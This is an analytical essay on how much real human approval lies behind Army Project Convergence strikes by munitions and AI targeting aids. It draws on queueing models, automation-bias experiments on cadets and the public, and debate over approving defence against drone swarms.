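An approval like Bennett's needs a working radio link. At Fort Irwin, ridges and other obstacles sometimes cut the scouts' connection, and jamming disturbed the video until soldiers flew the drones higher. If the link fails before the operator has approved anything, a drone that really waits for approval can't attack. This is the safer way to fail, but a strong enough jammer could protect a target, so the makers have a reason to move more of the work onto the drone. Anduril said it was looking for ways to "streamline and accelerate" targeting in future versions, which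 could mean anything from a simpler menu to software that marks targets for the operator.

### Who approved the LRPM's target?

The U.S. Army reports that an LRPM launched from a crewed aircraft "independently identified" a high-priority threat and destroyed it. To work out what a person did in this demonstration, it helps to separate three kinds of approval:

| A person approves | What the munition still has to do | Directive's category |
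|---|---|---|
| The launch | Depends on the instructions it carries | Impossible to tell from this alone |
| A particular target | Find that vehicle and hit it | Semi-autonomous |
| A type of target | Decide which vehicles are of that type and attack one | Autonomous |

The munition left a crewed aircraft, so somebody presumably approved the launch, but the Army's account doesn't support any further conclusion about approval. Its wording fits three possibilities: somebody approved the vehicle as a target before the launch, somebody approved it from the munition's video just before impact, or the crew launched the munition to attack any vehicle of a certain type.

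Approving a type of target is an old idea. Just Security gives the example of the Harpy, an Israeli drone from the early 1990s that searches for enemy radars and dives into them. A person decides to attack radars in an area, and the drone finds one. A radar that is switched on emits a signal the drone can recognize, so it is much easier to classify than a silent vehicle under a camouflage net.

The directive counts some weapons that find their own targets as semi-autonomous, so the word "independently" doesn't settle the matter. For example, an operator may select a launcher as the target and send a homing munition that looks for it only on arrival. The operator still counts as having selected the target if the procedures make it as likely as possible that nothing else is in view when the seeker switches on.

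How likely that is depends on the age of the information. Suppose similar vehicles are scattered at random over the desert, with an average of one for every 10 square kilometres. If A is the area that the munition has to search, in square kilometres, the chance that it contains no vehicle other than the right one is

e^(−A/10)

If the launcher can't have moved more than 1 km, A is about 3 and the chance is 73 per cent. If it could have moved 3 km, A is about 28 and the chance falls to 6 per cent. The operator approved the same launcher in both cases, but in the second the software almost certainly has to choose between several vehicles, and the approval does much less to determine which one is hit.

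Just Security describes a similar problem with a group of targets. A brigade sends a swarm against a formation of tanks that a scout saw 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered by the time the swarm arrives. A tank driving at 36 km/h could be anywhere within 12 km of its old position, an area of about 450 square kilometres, or a sixth of Fort Irwin. The directive doesn't make clear whether the swarm may hunt for the tanks one by one. The swarm could easily attack a tank that was never part of the formation.

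There is some evidence that a person approved the LRPM's target. The LRPM is based on Anduril's Altius-700, and Anduril's chief executive said in a 2023 interview, cited by Just Security, that when an Altius found a possible target, the operator still had to decide whether to attack. In Morocco, two months before PC-C6, programme staff handed the LRPMs to soldiers for the last part of the flight, so a soldier could have made that decision. The Army had also promised since 2020 to keep people in the loop.

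However, Anduril has marketed the Altius as having an operator "on the loop", and according to Just Security, it could plausibly count as an autonomous weapon by some measures. The Army advertises "collaborative, autonomous operations" for its launched drones in its article. The LRPM also carries a government-designed payload, so an interview about Anduril's drones from three years earlier may not describe how it works.

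A person probably approved the target at Fort Irwin, but this is an inference from the Army's habits, not something the Army has reported. The Army's article also mentions no approval for the strike by two scouts and an LRPM. It describes drones sending coordinates up to a corps so that the corps could decide on further attacks, which suggests that people made such decisions there, but it doesn't connect this process to the strike.

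The Army should be able to clear this up. The directive requires the Pentagon's acquisition rules to make officials document why a weapon is exempt from senior review, before formal development and again before fielding. If the LRPM counts as semi-autonomous, there should eventually be a document explaining why. If it doesn't, senior officials must approve it before the Army fields it in 2027, unless it gets a waiver.

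## How much can a person check in the time allowed?

Brigadier General Coffman told Breaking Defense that before artillery fired at Yuma, "a human must confirm" that the detected forces were an enemy or a threat. The operator therefore had to check the software's identification and approve the shot. If the whole chain took 20 seconds, the operator had less than that to do both.

### The case for fast approval

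The Army argues that software takes over the clerical work and leaves the judgment to people. Stars and Stripes reports that General Murray described the aim at Yuma as letting people and machines each "do what they do best". An operator who no longer has to copy grid references or phone around for a free gun can spend that time looking at the target. The new process would still be much faster than the old one even if the operator looked for a full minute.

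Speed can also save soldiers' lives. In the CSIS discussion after PC21, Lieutenant General Richardson said a unit that fires sooner can move sooner, before the enemy fires back. An enemy launcher that escapes during a long check may go on to hit somebody else.

People also make terrible mistakes when the software is right. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. According to the paper, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification under extreme stress.

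They also describe the Maven Smart System, a newer American targeting program with which 20 people in an Army corps matched the performance of an Iraq war targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000. A staff of 20 has fewer people who might notice a mistake, though most of the 2,000 presumably weren't checking targets.

The approver gets the time that software saves only if commanders allow it. Published accounts of Project Convergence don't mention a minimum time for looking at a target. The Army promoted the total time, which gets shorter when the operator clicks sooner.

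### Approving by habit

The main worry is that an operator who sees only a processed recommendation will get used to accepting it. *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?*, from JAPCC, a NATO-accredited centre on air power, describes how people come to trust automated results and disregard contrary information. Monotony, fatigue and long periods with few critical decisions contribute to this. People supervising automation also tend to choose whatever takes the least mental effort.

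Accurate software creates this kind of work. If it is right 99 times out of 100 and proposes one target a minute, the approver will see a wrong target once every 100 minutes on average. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review which found that people made more of these errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

Better software can reduce wrong attacks even if the approver becomes less alert. Suppose one program gets 100 of 1,000 targets wrong and an alert approver catches 90 of the mistakes, leaving 10 wrong attacks. A better program gets only 10 wrong and a bored approver catches five, leaving five wrong attacks. But the approver now prevents five mistakes instead of 90, so the system's safety depends much more on the software.

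FIRESTORM's choice of weapon was especially hard to check because it depended on so many inputs. Its programme manager, Ketula Patel, told AFCEA that "you need to look at all of those factors" to see whether a recommendation was right. An engineer can do that after a run, but C4ISRNET's *The Army just conducted a massive test of its battlefield artificial intelligence* (2020) describes operators sending orders within seconds of identifying a threat, which is too little time to look at every factor. Operators would usually do better to use those seconds to check the target's identity, since a poor choice of weapon may only waste a shell.

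### What an approver needs to catch a mistake

The approver needs some evidence besides the recommendation. An image may show that a reported launcher is actually a lorry, and a second view may expose a decoy. If the software displays a confidence level for each identification, the approver can spend the most time on the doubtful ones. Even a correctly identified target may be a bad one to attack if friendly troops or civilians are close by. The approver also needs enough time to refuse, and the guns must not fire before the approver decides.

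| What the approver needs | PC20: satellite to cannon | PC21: ground robots | PC-C4: hunter and killer teams | PC-C6: Bolt-M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image of the target | Available from the map | Sent to the command centre | Live video | Live video |
| Software's confidence | Not reported | Not reported | Soldiers identified targets themselves | Soldiers identified targets themselves |
| Second view | A drone, in some engagements | Another robot or drone | A separate team's drone | A scout drone, in some attacks |
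| Friendly forces nearby | On the shared map | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| Civilians nearby | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| Time for approval | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |

The soldiers with the least automated targeting, such as the hunter and killer teams that Young and Winstead describe, seem to have had the best view of their targets. Nobody has published how often operators at Yuma opened an image before approving a shot.

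Colonel Magsig, who directed PC21, wanted to keep network capacity free for the pictures that commanders use when deciding whether to use lethal force. He expected commanders in the next war to receive small amounts of data, enough to give them a "level of comfort", instead of full video. That seems the wrong standard, because a sharp picture of a good decoy would be comforting too. The picture has to be detailed enough that it could change the commander's mind.

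Stars and Stripes reports that FIRESTORM decided "with confidence" whether an object was a target, but does not mention whether the operator saw a confidence score. A score would help only if it were accurate, so that, for example, about nine in ten of the objects the software marks as 90 per cent certain were real targets.

Published accounts don't mention any civilian vehicles among the mock-up targets at Yuma, and this is their most worrying gap. If every object on a range is an enemy, an operator can approve every strike without making a mistake.

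### When targets have to queue

A person who can comfortably check one target may struggle with a stream of them. The following example is illustrative, and none of its numbers come from the Army. One approver takes 15 seconds per target on average, so could handle four a minute. Targets arrive at random, and the decision times also vary randomly, with many short decisions and a few long ones. Mathematicians call this the M/M/1 queue. The average time from a target's arrival to the end of the decision is

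W = 1 / (μ − λ)

where μ is the number of targets the approver can handle per minute, λ is the number that arrive per minute, and W is in minutes.

| Approvers | Targets per minute | Average decision | Average wait plus decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1 | 15 s | 20 s |
| One | 3 | 15 s | 60 s |
| One | 3 | 18 s | 180 s |
| One | 3 | 10 s | 20 s |
| Two, sharing one queue | 3 | 15 s | about 17 s |

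At one target a minute, the average target waits five seconds before the approver gets to it. At three a minute it waits 45 seconds, even though the approver is idle a quarter of the time. Delays build up because several targets sometimes arrive together or one decision takes unusually long. At four a minute, the queue keeps growing.

The third and fourth rows show why an approver who sees targets piling up on the screen might start to hurry without being ordered to. Spending three more seconds on each target triples the total time from 60 seconds to three minutes, while spending five seconds less cuts it to 20 seconds.

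Adding a second approver solves most of the problem without making anyone hurry. The unit would need another person trained and authorized to approve fire, and software that assigns each target to only one approver. The formula for two approvers is slightly different.

Approving targets in groups is less helpful than it looks. Suppose the same three targets a minute arrive in groups of three, at random times but averaging one group a minute. If the approver spends 15 seconds on each group, waiting and review take 20 seconds on average, but each target gets only five seconds of attention. At 30 seconds per group, the average total is 60 seconds, the same as when the targets arrived separately. If the approver gives each target the original 15 seconds, or 45 seconds per group, the average total rises to three minutes.

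Grouping targets therefore saves time only if the approver spends less time on each one. That may be reasonable for three tanks driving in a column, since one picture can show them all, but for three vehicles in different villages it would mostly mean checking each one less thoroughly.

Real battles would probably be harder on the approver than this model, because targets tend to appear in bursts, such as when an attack begins. No published account gives the rate at which targets reached an operator at Project Convergence, so we can't tell whether queues formed there.

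### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice even when there is good reason not to. Kahn and colleagues tested it in May 2025 on 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from nine countries who had taken the same test in 2022. All 702 were aged 25 or under and had some university education.

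Participants had to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy. They had seven or ten seconds to look. After they answered, an AI system or a human analyst gave advice, which was sometimes wrong, and participants could then change their answer. In some rounds they got no advice.

In the easier rounds, where participants could see enough to get the answer right, cadets followed wrong AI advice 3.9 per cent of the time and the public 9.0 per cent. The totals behind these percentages include rounds in which the advice was correct. For rounds with wrong advice only, the estimated rates are 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public, based on a statistical model that adjusts for differences between the groups.

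Kahn and colleagues think that military education and training with AI may explain the difference, though they can't prove it. The cadets were also better at the task, getting 77 per cent of the practice rounds right, while the public got 52 per cent, about the same as guessing. The model adjusts for practice scores, but people who can do a task have more reason to trust their own answer.

The cadets also changed their answers more often when told that the adviser had been extensively tested (8.5 per cent of rounds) than when told that testing was still under way (4.6 per cent). The public hardly distinguished between the two. This suggests that trained operators would make good use of information about the software's reliability if the Army put it on the screen.

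The study also reports that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4 per cent of rounds, about the same as the public. This figure probably overstates their stubbornness. The count covers 516 rounds, which is close to the estimated total of easier rounds with AI advice (236 × 5 × 0.44 ≈ 519). It therefore seems to include rounds in which the cadet already agreed with the AI and had no reason to switch.

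Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, found much more deference. They ran a simulated drone-strike task with 135 people in a laboratory and 423 online. Participants saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, each marked with an enemy or civilian symbol. One image then reappeared without its symbol. Participants said which symbol they remembered, received a robot's opinion, answered again, and then chose whether to fire a missile.

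The robot's advice was random, but participants knew only that it could make mistakes. When it disagreed with them, they reversed their identification 58 per cent of the time in the laboratory and 67 per cent online. In the laboratory, 72 per cent of their first answers were right, but after the robot disagreed, only 54 per cent of their final answers were right. People who changed their minds had been less confident to begin with.

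The contrast with the cadets may come partly from the evidence participants had. In the easier aircraft rounds, they could compare what they saw with a guide, while in the drone task they had only their memory of a briefly shown symbol. If that explains much of the difference, an operator with a clear image should resist bad advice better than one with only a dot on a map.

Experience may help, but studies disagree on how much. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. All four that didn't had tested experts on tasks that matched their work. Of the nine that did, those that also tested experts on such tasks found much weaker bias.

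*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a medical experiment in which wrong AI suggestions greatly reduced radiologists' accuracy. Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built up trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. On those 12, the accuracy of very experienced radiologists fell from 82 per cent to 46 per cent, and that of the least experienced fell from 80 per cent to 20 per cent.

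Tiredness could make things worse by making operators more confident in their mistakes. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* reports an experiment on detecting undersea threats in which software that pointed out possible targets didn't improve people's performance when they were alert. When they were tired, they became more confident in their false alarms. A commander who asks a tired operator "are you sure?" may therefore be misled by the answer.

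### How far the results transfer

We can't estimate an error rate for Project Convergence from these experiments. Holbrook and colleagues say their task bears no resemblance to real military procedures, and their participants weren't trained operators. West Point cadets are closer to the people who would use these systems, but they took the test as an online survey for a little course credit. The Army's operators could also ask a colleague or, in some cases, send a drone for another look.

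Both targeting experiments were easier than the job at Yuma in one respect, because participants made up their own minds before they saw any advice. FIRESTORM's operators saw its recommendation first, so they may have had no opinion of their own to defend. Holbrook and colleagues suggest that making people think before they see the AI's answer might help. The Army could do this by first showing the operator the image and asking what it shows, which would add several seconds per target.

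The results have little bearing on the soldiers who flew the Bolt-M in 2026, since they picked out their targets themselves.

### Murray on drone swarms

At a CSIS event in January 2021, General Murray raised the possibility of less human control. Osborn, in *Autonomous Weapons May Fire Without Humans .. But Only on Defense*, dates the remarks to 26 January, but CSIS's *Project Convergence and Army Modernization* (2021) dates the event to 25 January.

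Defense One's *2021 Is the Year the Small Drone Arms Race Heats Up* (2021) quotes Murray most fully. He said a person might have to make the first decision when defending against a swarm, but "I'm just not sure any human can keep up". He also asked how much human involvement was necessary for decisions that were "non-lethal" from a human standpoint, since destroying a drone kills nobody aboard.

He returned to the subject that April at an event on the law of war. According to the Association of the United States Army's *Race for Speed is A New Army Priority*, he asked whether a person could make 100 separate decisions against a swarm of 100 drones. He wanted a public debate and said the Army would follow the policy lawmakers set.

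Murray is clearly right about the arithmetic. Suppose 100 drones are 3 km away and approaching at 108 km/h. They would arrive in 100 seconds, and an approver who takes 15 seconds per drone could decide on only six in that time. Deciding on all 100 would take about 15 approvers working without a pause. A single decision to defend against the whole swarm would be far more practical.

Colonel Marc Pelini of the Pentagon's counter-drone office said in ASDNews' *DOD Official Discusses Unmanned Aircraft Systems, Human Decision-Making, AI* (2021) that "we don't have the authority to have a human out of the loop". He attributed this to Pentagon policy, although the directive on autonomous weapons does not generally require a person to approve every target.

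Murray's argument doesn't apply to most of the attacks at Project Convergence. Defenders have to fire before an incoming swarm reaches them, and shooting down the wrong drone usually destroys only a machine. A vehicle on the ground may have people inside, and the Army can often wait another minute before attacking it. A rocket launcher that is about to fire is an exception, because people could die if the Army waits.

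Defending against a swarm can also endanger people. A helicopter could fly through the area, and shells that miss a drone could hit people when they fall. The Vincennes was also defending itself when it shot down the airliner. A single approval for a swarm would be much safer if it covered a limited area and a few minutes, and if the software could reliably recognise crewed aircraft.

### No published count of refusals

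There appears to be no public data on whether operators in Project Convergence ever rejected a recommended target because they thought the software had misidentified it, or approved one they should have rejected.

The Army may have some of this information in its records from PC21. But Gary Lambert, who led the data analysis there, said that his team chose what to collect based on five questions agreed by senior officers from all the services. One was about how AI and related technologies could help speed up decisions, but none covered how well people checked the software's recommendations.

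The Army could measure how often operators miss wrong targets by secretly placing some among the real ones, such as civilian lorries that the software has labelled as launchers. It would need a fair number of them, because even a perfect score on 20 wouldn't prove that an operator rarely misses one. An operator who misses 14 per cent of wrong targets would still have about a 5 per cent chance of catching all 20 (0.86²⁰).
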